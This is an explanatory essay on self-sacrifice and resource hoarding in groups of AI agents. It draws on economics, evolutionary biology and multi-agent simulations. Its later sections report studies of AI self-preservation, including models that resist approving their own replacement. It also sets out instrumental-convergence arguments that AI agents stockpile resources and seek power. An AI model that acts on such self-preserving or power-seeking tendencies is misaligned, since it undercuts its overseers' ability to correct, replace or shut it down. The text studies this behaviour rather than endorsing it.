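# Self-sacrifice and resource hoarding in groups of AI agents with a shared objective

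## What counts as self-sacrifice or hoarding when the actors are AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools and some form of memory, that observes a situation and chooses actions over many steps. When several agents work towards one goal, one may sacrifice its own budget, task or continued operation so that the others do better. The group may also hoard money, computing time, access or information that it has no current use for. Most of the direct evidence for these behaviours comes from small simulations, and most of the vocabulary comes from economics, biology and moral philosophy, which developed it for people and animals.

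Suppose an agent holds 100 units of energy and its partner has run out and stopped. The agent transfers 90 units, which restarts the partner, but the donor has only 10 units left and soon runs out itself. This example follows the rules of a simulation described in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026). Five language-model agents use energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, and they earn energy by answering exam questions. An agent at zero is deactivated and cannot act again until it receives a donation. Doing nothing still uses 10 units a round, plus the energy for the tokens the agent generates in deciding to do nothing, so the donor's last 10 units will not last a round. Even its original 100 units were less than the three smaller models in the main experiment used in an average round, which ranged from 104 to 196 units.

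In such settings, "survival", "death" and "sacrifice" describe an agent's operation and resources, not any experience it might have. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only as an analogy.

### One goal or several

Hansen and colleagues ran their simulation with two one-sentence goals. "Your goal is to maximize your own energy" is an individual objective because it concerns only the agent's own outcome. "Your goal is to maximize the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined" is a shared objective, one goal that every agent in the group receives.

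Team theory, used in engineering and economics, covers groups of the second kind, in which all members have identical preferences about a common outcome. Even in these groups, the best result for the team can be bad for a member. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) gives the examples of a haulier that accepts a longer route to lower the cost of the whole network, and a wireless device that uses extra energy to pass on other devices' data.

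In most real groups, the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed, so the agents can gain from cooperating but also have reasons to compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls these settings "mixed-motive". The cooperative version of the Energy Society may be a mild case, because the agents have instructions to serve the group but also to treat staying active as a primary motivation.

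Mixed motives can create a collective-action problem. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as a situation in which every member of a group is better off if all do something than if none do, but conflicting interests threaten to leave everyone worse off. Mancur Olson and Elinor Ostrom wrote the best-known accounts of how human groups manage such problems or fail to.

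The usual example involves a public good, which benefits every member of a group whether or not they contributed to it. Suppose five agents have 100 units each and share a library of solved problems that saves everyone work. Every 100 units contributed to the library produce 200 units of savings, or 40 for each agent. If all five contribute their 100 units, each ends up with 200.

Free-riding means enjoying the benefit and leaving the cost to others. If the other four agents pay, an agent that keeps its 100 units ends with 260, compared with 200 if it pays too. If nobody else pays, it ends with 100 by keeping its money and 40 by paying. So an agent with an individual objective does better by not paying, whatever the others do, but if all five reason this way, each ends with only 100. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of the same problem in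 working systems, where agents with separate but connected tasks may do as little as possible and rely on the others' efforts.

A commons is a shared resource that anyone in the group can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces. For AI agents it might be a joint quota of calls to a paid service. Here an agent contributes by giving up some of what it could take. If no agent holds back, the resource runs out, which is called the "tragedy of the commons".

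If the five agents share an objective, their interests no longer conflict. A contribution of 100 units yields 200, which raises the group's total by 100, so each agent should contribute without waiting to see what the others do. The agents can still fail to coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coordination problems, in which members want the same outcome but miss it for lack of information, from collective action problems. For example, two agents in the Energy Society may pick the same exam question and split a single reward, though both want the total to grow.

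### Three conditions for self-sacrifice

Paying for the library leaves the agent 60 units poorer and the group 100 units richer. Self-sacrifice requires such a loss to the agent and an expected gain to the group, and the agent must be aware of both.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, counts an act as self-sacrifice only if some alternative would have left the agent better off overall, so giving up a small good now for a larger one later does not qualify. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, adds that people presumably keep the term for large losses. The donor with 100 units meets both conditions. It could have kept the energy and tried an easy question worth 200, and by donating it lost the ability to act at all.

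The transfer in that case does not add to the group's total, because it only splits the same 100 units into 90 for the partner and 10 for the donor. The group gains only if the partner goes on to earn more with its 90 units than the donor would have earned with 100. If the donor had grounds to expect this and it does not happen, the act is a wasted sacrifice, meaning that the donor gave up resources to help the group but the group did not benefit.

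The biological definition of altruism does not require awareness. *The Limits of Our Explanation* recounts that W. D. Hamilton classified social behaviour by its effects alone. Under his classification, altruism is any behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime fitness and raises the recipient's, so even bacteria can be altruistic. Heathwood and Overvold do require awareness, because they want to distinguish a sacrifice from a mere loss. For a program, awareness can mean just that the agent had information about both consequences when it chose, and that the information affected its choice.

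An accidental loss does not count as self-sacrifice, even if it helps the group, because the agent did not foresee it. For example, an agent might misjudge how many tokens a hard question will take, run out, and leave an easy question for a partner.

Obeying an order given without a reason also fails the test for self-sacrifice. If a coordinating agent tells another to transfer 90 units and doesn't explain why, the second agent can see what it will lose but has no view about what the group will gain. However, Overvold treats acting from duty as one way of wanting to do something, so an agent that understands what the order is for, and could have refused, may well be making a sacrifice when it complies. The transfer looks the same in the log either way, so to tell the cases apart, an observer has to know what the agent was told and what it could work out.

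Repaying a favour generally doesn't involve the loss that self-sacrifice requires. *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* explains that in what biologists call reciprocal altruism, a later gift makes up for the loss from the first. Neither side need therefore lose over the whole exchange. Agents in the Energy Society could trade in this way, since each has a record of its last ten rounds, including any donations it received. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* lists altruism, formal obligation and the repayment of favours as separate kinds of cooperation with different motives. However, an agent that repays a debt in the last round, when it can receive no further help, does lose something compared with defaulting, so by Heathwood's comparison it meets the condition of loss.

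### Hoarding, buffers and idle capacity

Hoarding is holding more of a resource or capability than foreseeable needs justify, while others could use it. A buffer is a stock held against a foreseeable shortage and sized to the risk. If an agent spends 130 units a round and gets half its questions wrong, a stock of 400 carries it through three failures in a row. That is a sensible buffer, because the chance that its next four attempts all fail is one in sixteen. The same agent is hoarding if it holds 4,000 units with a few rounds left to play and a deactivated partner.

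There is no sharp line between a reasonable reserve and hoarding, and how much an agent should keep depends on what happens if it runs out. In the Energy Society, a donation can revive an agent that has run out of energy. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which an agent that reaches zero energy is permanently removed, so a larger reserve is easier to justify there.

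Unlike a buffer, saving has a definite purpose, such as when an agent puts aside 300 units because it plans to attempt a hard question next round. Capacity may also sit idle without any decision to hold it, as when an agent finishes early and a colleague who needs its unused computing quota never finds out. A message would fix that, but it wouldn't fix hoarding, because a hoarder already knows about the colleague's need.

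A large stock is also harmless when no other agent is short. In one variant of their experiment, Hansen and colleagues made tokens use the same small amount of energy for all models. Every agent earned more energy than it used, and the surplus piled up. None ran out, and none donated.

An agent can also hold something another badly needs without hoarding it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) sets up a shared queue for computing jobs with just enough capacity for one agent to meet its deadline. A second agent then arrives and can run nothing unless the first pauses or cancels some of its work. The first agent needs all the capacity it holds. If its deadline were a week later, the same refusal to make room would start to look like hoarding.

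Energy and computing time are easy examples of resources because they can be counted. Agents can also store capabilities, such as a working tool, a password, a place in a booking system or knowledge about the task. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, note that OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, bar the assistant from accumulating compute, data, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, raise the possibility that cliques could keep information to themselves and that wealthy users' agents could take all the appointment slots.

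Of those last two, a slot is like energy, because one agent's use of it excludes another's. An agent that shares information still has it, so the usual reason for keeping a buffer, that the agent may need it later, doesn't justify withholding information. There might be other reasons to withhold it, such as limiting how many agents can misuse a password.

### What an agent can lose

Self-sacrifice requires a self, and it is unusually hard to say what a language model's self includes. An agent's parts can end separately, whereas a person's body, memories and projects normally end together.

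| What the agent gives up | What it loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The means to act | Its memory and weights; new funds may restart it |
| Task or score | Success at its own assignment | The running agent |
| Running instance | One process and its live context | The weights, and any memory stored outside the process |
| Memory | Its individual history | The model's general knowledge and habits |
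| Stored weights | The trained model, if no copy exists | Records and other models |

Many instances can run at the same time from one set of weights, the numbers that training produces, so losing an instance is a much smaller event than losing the model. Companies may also keep the weights of models they no longer offer. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released Claude model for at least as long as the company exists. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that two agents may have the same persona but accumulate different memories, and that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes.

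This leaves open which of these things the agent is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that account, the entity ends when the thread ends, even if the weights are still stored.

A model's behaviour may depend on what it has learned to treat as itself. Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to (the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences) and when that thing ends, but expressed no wishes or values. They then asked each model to approve a proposal to shut down its current deployment, delete that deployment's parameters and give the work to an identical deployment elsewhere. Before this training, the models approved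 47% of the time. Models trained to identify with their goal approved 95% of the time, those trained to identify with their weights 74%, and those trained to identify with the running instance 11%. When the replacement was an unrelated model, approval among models that identified with their weights fell to 18%.

The models, trained with a single random seed, only answered multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations. Still, the pattern bears on the condition that self-sacrifice must involve a loss to the agent. A model that identifies with its goal may represent shutting itself down for the group as no loss, provided that something else carries the goal on, even though an observer would count one instance lost.

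### A society or one distributed system

The same doubt arises about the group. Lee and colleagues argue that agents form a society only if they have individualised objectives, goals that each could pursue even against the other agents or the system as a whole. These goals may be alike in content, so traders who each maximise their own profit can form a society. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together do not, because none of them has any purpose apart from the code. Lee and colleagues regard the three together as the smallest unit that acts independently, and call the alternative to a society "a coordinated hive-mind".

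If that is right, the donor's 90 units moved between two accounts with the same owner, which is reallocation rather than sacrifice. Cassel and colleagues raise the related possibility that, for agents that treat the swarm as their identity, what looks like helping others would be helping a larger self.

The cooperative Energy Society fits this picture only in part. Its agents run on five different models, and each has its own energy balance and commits to an action without seeing the others' final decisions. Each agent's prompt also instructs it to stay active, which gives it something of its own to lose.

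Moral philosophy has an older version of the puzzle about agents with no instruction except the group's goal. Overvold imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to college, and who gives up his life so that an insurance payment can pay for it. If a person's interest is whatever he most wants, the father has acted in his own interest and sacrificed nothing, which seems absurd. Overvold proposed counting towards self-interest only those outcomes that require the person to exist. Heathwood thinks this restriction is unnecessary, because the long life still comes out ahead of the short one if we add up the desires satisfied and frustrated over each life the father could have led.

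Both were writing about human welfare, which an AI agent may not have. Overvold's restriction still applies as a rule for what to count. The agent's own energy, score, memory and running time are counted separately from the group's total. By that rule, the donor made a sacrifice even if its only goal was the group's total, because the loss fell on its own resources.

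## Why would a shared objective lead an agent to give itself up?

An agent whose only goal is to maximize the group's total energy treats losing 100 units of its own as exactly as bad as a partner losing 100. If the group would end up with more energy because the agent stopped, then stopping is the better choice, and the agent can work this out without any generosity by comparing the two totals.

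Economists studied decision-makers of this kind long before AI agents existed. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, started with teams as a first step towards a theory of organisations because they were a particularly simple case. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, notes that team members control different decisions and may have different information. They therefore have to work out who should do what, which is most of the difficulty with sacrifice.

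### When stopping helps the total

Suppose the donor with 100 units and its deactivated partner from the earlier example have one round left, a correct answer earns 200 units, and trying a question uses up all of an agent's energy. The donor has a 40% chance of answering correctly, so if it keeps its energy, the group can expect to end with 80 units. The partner is better at the remaining questions and would have a 70% chance with 90 units, so if the donor transfers them, the group can expect 140. An agent with an individual objective keeps its energy because it expects 80 units if it does and none if it donates, while an agent with the shared objective donates because the group can then expect 60 more units.

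In general, a team member should give something up if the others' expected contribution to the result rises by more than its own falls, counting what it could have contributed later. Suppose that more rounds remain, that deactivation is permanent, and that the donor could expect to add another 100 units in those rounds, while the partner could add nothing after this question. The expected total is now 140 units if the donor gives up its energy and 180 if it doesn't, so it should keep its energy. If the partner could use its winnings to revive the donor, the donor would not lose all its later earnings, and donating might be the better choice.

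The donor's energy counts at full value here only because the goal is the group's total energy, which includes the donor's. With a goal such as fixing a bug before a deadline, leftover energy has no value in itself. An agent that cared only about the fix would use up all its energy to raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, unless the group had some later use for the agent or its energy. So a goal about a task can justify much larger sacrifices than a goal about the group's total resources.

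Such a sacrifice is also stable. The best joint plan for a team is always a Nash equilibrium, which means that no member can improve on it by changing only its own part. Marschak and Radner made this point in 1972, and Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) repeat it in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. If the best plan has one agent running out of energy, that agent has no reason to back out, whereas a person picked for a dangerous job usually does.

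### Exact copies and Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a very similar inequality. Hamilton showed that a behaviour that reduces the actor's reproduction and increases another individual's can spread through a population if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the actor's loss and *b* is the recipient's gain. The relatedness *r* measures how much more genetically alike the two are than two random members of the population. If *r* is 0.5, the gain has to be more than twice the loss. For exact copies *r* is 1, and the rule reduces to *b* > *c*, which is the team condition.

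*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots a few centimetres long. Eight robots and eight food items shared an arena, and a robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the white wall. It could keep the reward or share it equally among the other seven robots. A small neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the network's 33 connection weights. Robots with more reward, including what they received from others, were more likely to pass on their genes.

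This design let the researchers set each part of the inequality separately. They controlled relatedness by varying the proportion of clones in each group, from eight unrelated robots to eight identical ones, and controlled cost and benefit by changing the value of kept and shared items. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios and evolved 20 separate populations for each combination. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations.

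The robots started with random genes and shared about half their items. By the end, they shared most items when *r* was greater than *c/b* and few when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the level of sharing did not differ significantly from the starting level, as the rule predicts. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar result from separate simulations of pairs. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often, while robots paired with random partners evolved to help less often than chance.

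The fit is impressive, but Waibel and colleagues chose a task in which costs and benefits add up, and they note that this is often not true of natural systems. The robots also had no memory and did not predict what sharing would do. They were altruists in the biological sense, but they did not meet the awareness condition for self-sacrifice, and they gave up a chance of reproducing rather than their continued operation.

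Hamilton's rule explains which inherited behaviours become common over generations, so it does not directly apply to language-model agents, even though a group of them often consists of copies of one model. Running instances do not reproduce, and when one gives its budget to another, the number of future copies of their weights normally stays the same. Two identical copies are rivals if each is instructed to maximise its own energy. The agents in the cooperative Energy Society run on five different models, but the team condition applies to them because they have the same goal.

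An earlier robot experiment, *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009), separated the effects of relatedness and team-level selection. Teams of ten robots worked in an arena with six small tokens and four large ones. A robot could move a small token alone and earn a point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for every team member, including those that had not helped, so robots that helped with large tokens fell behind teammates that did not. Some teams consisted of clones and others of unrelated robots. For both kinds of team, the researchers tested selecting the best individuals for reproduction and selecting the best teams.

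Clones evolved to favour the large tokens whether selection acted on individuals or on whole teams. Unrelated robots did so only under team selection, and went mainly for the small tokens when they competed as individuals. Either shared genes or a shared measure of success was therefore enough to sustain cooperation that disadvantaged the individual. Teams of clones still scored higher overall, partly because selecting a whole team of unrelated robots also preserves its poor performers.

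Some engineers have merged the two ideas by redefining *r* as the weight an agent gives to other agents' success, which can take any value from 0 for an individual objective to 1 for a shared one. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces reproduction with the rate at which an agent completes tasks, and derives relatedness from the agents' tasks and goals. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) keeps artificial genes, but gives each agent its own reward plus the others' rewards, weighted by genetic similarity. With a similarity of three quarters, an action that loses an agent 3 points is worth taking if the other agent gains more than 4.

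### Five agents and one volunteer

So far it has been obvious which agent should make the sacrifice, but often several agents could do the job equally well and only one needs to. Suppose five agents depend on a stalled server, and any of them can restart it by abandoning its own work and losing 4 units. A restart brings each agent 10 units. A second volunteer would lose another 4 units and add no benefit. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed situations of this form, in which everyone would rather leave the job to someone else but all lose if nobody does it.

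Assume the agents cannot communicate and nothing distinguishes them, so each volunteers with the same probability *p* and holds back with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. An agent's choice matters only if the other four all hold back, which happens with probability *q*⁴.

A selfish agent that volunteers gets 10 − 4 = 6 for certain. If it holds back, it gets 10 unless all the others hold back too, which is 10(1 − *q*⁴) on average. If one choice were better than the other, every agent would make it, so in equilibrium they must be equal:

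6 = 10(1 − *q*⁴), so *q*⁴ = 0.4, *q* ≈ 0.795 and *p* ≈ 0.205.

The chance that nobody volunteers is *q*⁵ ≈ 0.32. For *n* agents, a benefit *v* to each and a loss *c* to any volunteer, the same steps give *q* = (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

Agents with a shared objective choose *p* to maximise the group's expected total. The restart is worth 50 to the group and happens unless all five hold back, and the expected cost is 4 for each of 5*p* volunteers. The total is therefore 50(1 − *q*⁵) − 20(1 − *q*). Its derivative with respect to *q* is −250*q*⁴ + 20, which is zero at the maximum:

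*q*⁴ = 0.08, so *q* ≈ 0.532 and *p* ≈ 0.468.

The chance that nobody volunteers is now only about 4%. Each agent counts the benefit to all *n* members instead of only its own, so *v* becomes *nv* in the general formula, which gives *q* = (*c*/(*nv*))^(1/(*n* − 1)).

| | Selfish agents | Shared objective, no communication | Shared objective, one agreed volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each agent volunteers | 20.5% | 46.8% | 100% for one, 0% for the rest |
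| Chance that nobody volunteers | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Average number of volunteers | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Expected group total | 30.0 | 38.5 | 46 |

The selfish agents average 6 units each, which is what they would get if all five volunteered every time. Diekmann observes that in this game generally, the equilibrium gives each player no more on average than the safe choice of volunteering.

A shared objective recovers a little over half of the lost value, but it wastes effort because two or more agents volunteer 77% of the time and exactly one does so only 19% of the time. If volunteering meant permanent deactivation, the group would usually lose at least one agent unnecessarily, even though no agent had made a mistake given what it knew.

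Only the volunteers with a shared objective are making a sacrifice. In equilibrium, a selfish agent expects 6 units whether or not it volunteers, so it loses nothing on average by volunteering. An agent with the shared objective expects 9.2 units in equilibrium if it holds back, because another agent will probably volunteer. Volunteering lowers its own expected payoff by 3.2 units and raises the combined expected payoff of the other four agents by the same amount. The group's expected total is therefore the same either way, which is why the agents are willing to randomise.

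Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, combines this calculation with Hamilton's rule. Archetti assumes that group members have relatedness *r* and divides the cost in the formula by *v*[1 + *r*(*n* − 1)]. Setting *r* to 0 gives the selfish formula, and setting it to 1 gives the formula for a shared objective. Five agents that weighted each other's outcomes at one half (*r* = 0.5) would fail to produce a volunteer about 8% of the time.

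Among selfish agents, a larger group is less likely to have a volunteer. When an agent loses three tenths as much by volunteering as it would from the damage, Archetti finds that nobody volunteers 9% of the time in a group of two, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of fifty. People seem to do better than this: *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that in experiments each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but studies typically don't find that larger groups fail more often. With a shared objective, a larger group can be more likely to have a volunteer. If the server supported ten agents instead of five, with the same loss from volunteering and the same benefit to each, nobody would volunteer only 3% of the time, but an average of three agents would volunteer.

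The waste arises because the agents are interchangeable. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If only one taxi has a permit for the workplace and only the other has one for the residential area, the right plan is clear. If the taxis are identical and cannot agree on roles, each can do no better than toss a coin, and the average score falls to 1.5.

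Copies of a language model may not even be able to choose at random whether to volunteer. If all five agents have the same weights and the same prompt, and always choose the most likely output, they will either all volunteer, for a total of 30, or all hold back, for a total of 0. A message, a numbered list of members or a small difference in how much each would lose by volunteering would settle who volunteers. Diekmann likewise concludes that the game has a definitive rational answer only if the players can communicate freely.

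### How an agent could acquire the disposition

The argument so far assumes an agent that pursues the group's result. Training with a team reward might produce such an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose every agent's score is the group's total. If groups end with more energy when a weak agent donates to a strong one, the algorithm will make such donations more likely, even though they leave the donor with nothing. Emmons and colleagues note that many systems also train one set of weights for all the agents. Those weights can come to encode a rule like "donate when you are the weakest", which applies to whichever instance is weakest in a given run.

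When agents share a team reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. In the server example, one volunteer produces a group total of 46. If all five agents receive that score, the algorithm reinforces the four that did nothing along with the one that acted. With two volunteers the score is 42, still far above zero, so the algorithm may reinforce the unnecessary volunteer too. One remedy is to score each agent by the difference its own action made. A lone volunteer then receives 46, a redundant one receives −4, and an agent that holds back receives 0.

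A team often benefits from a sacrifice after the agent that made it has been deactivated. If the training program stops recording an agent's rewards at deactivation, the agent's score includes the loss from the sacrifice but none of the benefit. Agents will then learn to avoid sacrifice, even though the designers meant to reward the team.

The experiment with large and small tokens shows how much these details can matter. In a further run with unrelated robots and individual selection, Waibel and colleagues at first rewarded only the two robots that moved each large token, giving them 5 points each, and the robots learned to favour large tokens. At generation 300, the researchers switched to giving one point to each of the ten team members. A large token was still worth 10 points in total, but by generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens and the teams scored less. Sharing the reward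 did not give the robots a shared objective, because they could still get ahead of their teammates by collecting private points from small tokens.

A quicker route is to instruct the agent in its prompt, either by stating the group's goal or by assigning a duty, such as handing over its budget when another agent runs out. It is harder to establish whether the agent then acts for the sake of the goal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six language-model agents play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Each agent had 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, the agents lost all their remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from zero to one.

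When that probability is zero, contributing to the pool lowers the contributor's payoff and the group's total by the same amount. Four of the five models still contributed. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but replacing this with neutral language did not reduce contributions. Most models contributed less when told that only their own final payoff mattered.

Neither concern for the group nor fear of the disaster can explain why the models still contribute when the risk of disaster is zero. Huynh and colleagues describe these contributions as a default, a fairly fixed habit of giving about an equal share. The experiment shows that an agent can make contributions that look like sacrifice without calculating the group's benefit. The base prompt never stated a goal, so the experiment did not test what the models would do with an explicit shared objective.

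The tendency to self-sacrifice also seems to depend on the model. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) defines altruistic sacrifice as an action that lowers the agent's own score and raises the system's. The models it tested fell into two types, egoistic and altruistic. This division persisted when the prompts changed, which suggests that it came from the models' training.

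Language models may sacrifice themselves partly because they imitate the human writing they were trained on, which includes many admiring accounts of soldiers, parents and rescuers who gave themselves up for others. When an agent reads that its team is about to fail and that only it can help, it may continue the familiar story by sacrificing itself. If so, its choice should depend more on how dramatic the situation sounds than on what the group stands to gain or lose. A researcher could test this by describing the same gains and losses once as a rescue and once as a dull accounting problem. The idea is plausible, but human writing also includes plenty of people who save themselves, so imitation alone cannot explain why a model would do one rather than the other.

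### Where the argument breaks down

An agent has to estimate how much it would contribute to the group if it carried on, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the donor in the first example thinks it has a 40% chance of answering correctly, but the real chance is 80%. It would have earned the group an expected 160 units by keeping its energy, so the donation that seemed to gain 60 units actually loses 20. An agent that overrates itself makes the opposite mistake and keeps energy that a partner would have used better. Copies are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. If five of them each conclude that they are the least useful member, the group may lose all five.

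A good estimate is not enough either. Huynh and colleagues asked their models, in separate calls, which of two strategies had the higher average payoff at different levels of risk. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer when the risk changed, but kept contributing about the same amount. The team condition describes what an agent would do if it acted on its estimates, and these agents apparently did not.

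The argument also changes if the goal includes the agent's own continuation, as it partly does in the cooperative Energy Society. An agent that values staying active at 100 units will refuse a donation that would stop it and gain the group 60. Even a goal that does not mention survival gives an agent some reason to keep running, because a stopped agent can do nothing more for the goal. AI safety researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. In a team, though, that reason lasts only while the agent can do more for the goal than the others could with its resources.

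Some shared goals rule out sacrifice in a less obvious way. If the goal is to keep as many agents running as possible, an agent that stops in order to revive one partner leaves the total unchanged, so it would have to revive at least two for the sacrifice to help.

Training could also instil self-preservation directly. This would have the same effect as a bonus for staying active, but nothing in the prompt would reveal it. A model might pick this up from human writing, or from long tasks that rewarded only agents that kept running. It could also arise by accident, since Hao and Ho made models much less willing to approve their own replacement just by teaching them to identify with the running instance. Two agents with the same objective might therefore behave quite differently when the group needs one of them to stop.

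Finally, operators may unintentionally remove the disposition by keeping the agents with the best individual results. Huynh and colleagues simulated this by letting agents copy the strategies of higher earners. Within any one group, agents that contribute less end up with more, so when the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached their target less often. In larger populations, where agents met in randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

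## Why would a group stockpile what it does not yet need?

An agent with a shared objective should hand over resources that a teammate can use better. By the same reasoning, it should keep resources that will do the group more good later than now. The resulting stockpile may be a sensible buffer or a hoard, and a short calculation is usually enough to distinguish the two.

### When another unit is worth keeping

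Suppose an agent does not know how much extra energy its next task will take. There is a 60% chance that it will need at least one extra unit, a 30% chance of at least two, a 12% chance of at least three and a 2% chance of four. The group loses 10 units of work for each unit of energy the agent lacks, and 1 unit of work for each unit of energy it holds, since a teammate could have used the held energy to do that much work in the meantime.

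The first stored unit prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The second prevents a loss of 3, the third 1.2 and the fourth only 0.2, so the agent should store three. In general, another unit is worth storing as long as

*pL* > *h*,

where *p* is the chance of needing that unit, *L* is the loss from lacking it and *h* is the cost of holding it. Economists call this kind of storage precautionary saving.

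The right amount to store can change a lot with the circumstances. If running out meant permanent deactivation and a loss of 100, the fourth unit would prevent an expected loss of 2 and be worth storing too. If a teammate had run out and could earn 5 with each unit, only the first would be worth keeping, and an agent that still held three would be hoarding two.

An agent with an individual objective ignores what its teammates could have earned with the units it stores. If storing each unit lowers its own payoff by only 0.1, it keeps all four units. Other things equal, a shared objective should therefore make private stocks smaller.

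Storing a unit can also make sense when no shortage is in sight. Suppose a spare unit would yield 5 now, but there is a one-in-four chance that a task worth 12 will turn up next round. If it doesn't, the agent can still use the unit for the task worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.75, which is 1.75 more than using the unit now. The same rule gives 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, because the agent has a one-in-four chance of wanting the unit for the better task and would lose 7 by not having it. Economists call this gain from keeping a choice open "option value." It exceeds a holding cost of 1, so the agent should wait.

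### One pool or five separate stocks

A group can often get the same protection from a smaller stock if its members share it. Suppose each of five agents has enough income to cover its average need, but the need varies from round to round with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 unit. If each agent holds one standard deviation as safety stock, the group holds 5 units.

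If the five needs are independent, one agent's bad round will often coincide with another's good one. Variances (the squares of standard deviations) add for independent quantities, so the group's total need has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24. A shared stock of 2.24 units therefore covers one standard deviation, as each agent's separate stock did, but is 55% smaller than the five separate stocks combined.

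The pool also protects the group better. If needs follow a bell curve, one standard deviation of stock is enough in about 84% of rounds. The pool therefore supplies everyone about 84% of the time, while five agents with separate stocks all have enough in only about 42% of rounds (0.84⁵). The advantage grows with the size of the group, because *n* agents need *n* units separately but only √*n* together. Twenty agents could share about 4.5 units instead of holding 20 separately.

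Agents with a shared objective have good reason to pool resources, so large private stocks suggest that something is preventing them from doing so. Transfers may be slow or use a lot of resources. If a donation takes a round to arrive but a shortage stops an agent immediately, the agent needs its own supply, however much its teammates hold.

The agents' needs may also rise and fall together. If the needs of every pair of agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the pooled stock has to be √(5 + 20*ρ*) units. That is 3.87 units at a correlation of 0.5 and 5 units at a correlation of 1, where pooling saves nothing. Copies of the same language model could easily have correlated needs, because they tend to find the same questions hard and may all depend on the same outside service.

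The remaining possibility is that the agents don't trust one another. An agent may doubt that its teammates will share, or that they have the same goal. If it expects the others to empty the pool, it may do best to withdraw first, as depositors do in a bank run. An experimenter could test for this by making transfers instant and each agent's needs independent of the others'. Agents that still kept large private stocks would be acting on distrust, or on a habit that had little to do with the group's needs.

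### Stockpiling as a means to almost any goal

The calculations so far assume a known need. According to the instrumental convergence argument, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running and to gather resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that intelligent systems would develop such tendencies unless people designed them carefully, even when their goals looked harmless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the argument after the way agents with different final goals converge on the same means, or instruments.

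*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates the incentive to stockpile with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so getting both becomes a subgoal. It has reason to get them early, because it can then use them for longer and keep competitors from taking them.

The same work considers a system that exists in many copies. Losing one copy matters less, but each will usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The same reasoning applies to stockpiles. An agent that is unsure whether its teammates share its goal has a reason to keep some energy back, whereas if it were sure, energy in their accounts would be as good as energy in its own, provided that they could use it equally well. LessWrong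 Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an exception to the usual drives, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave everything to the more capable one.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument using Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts *γ* times as much as a reward now, where *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

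They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and E is the average over many possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for *s* itself, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent gives weight to rewards far in the future.

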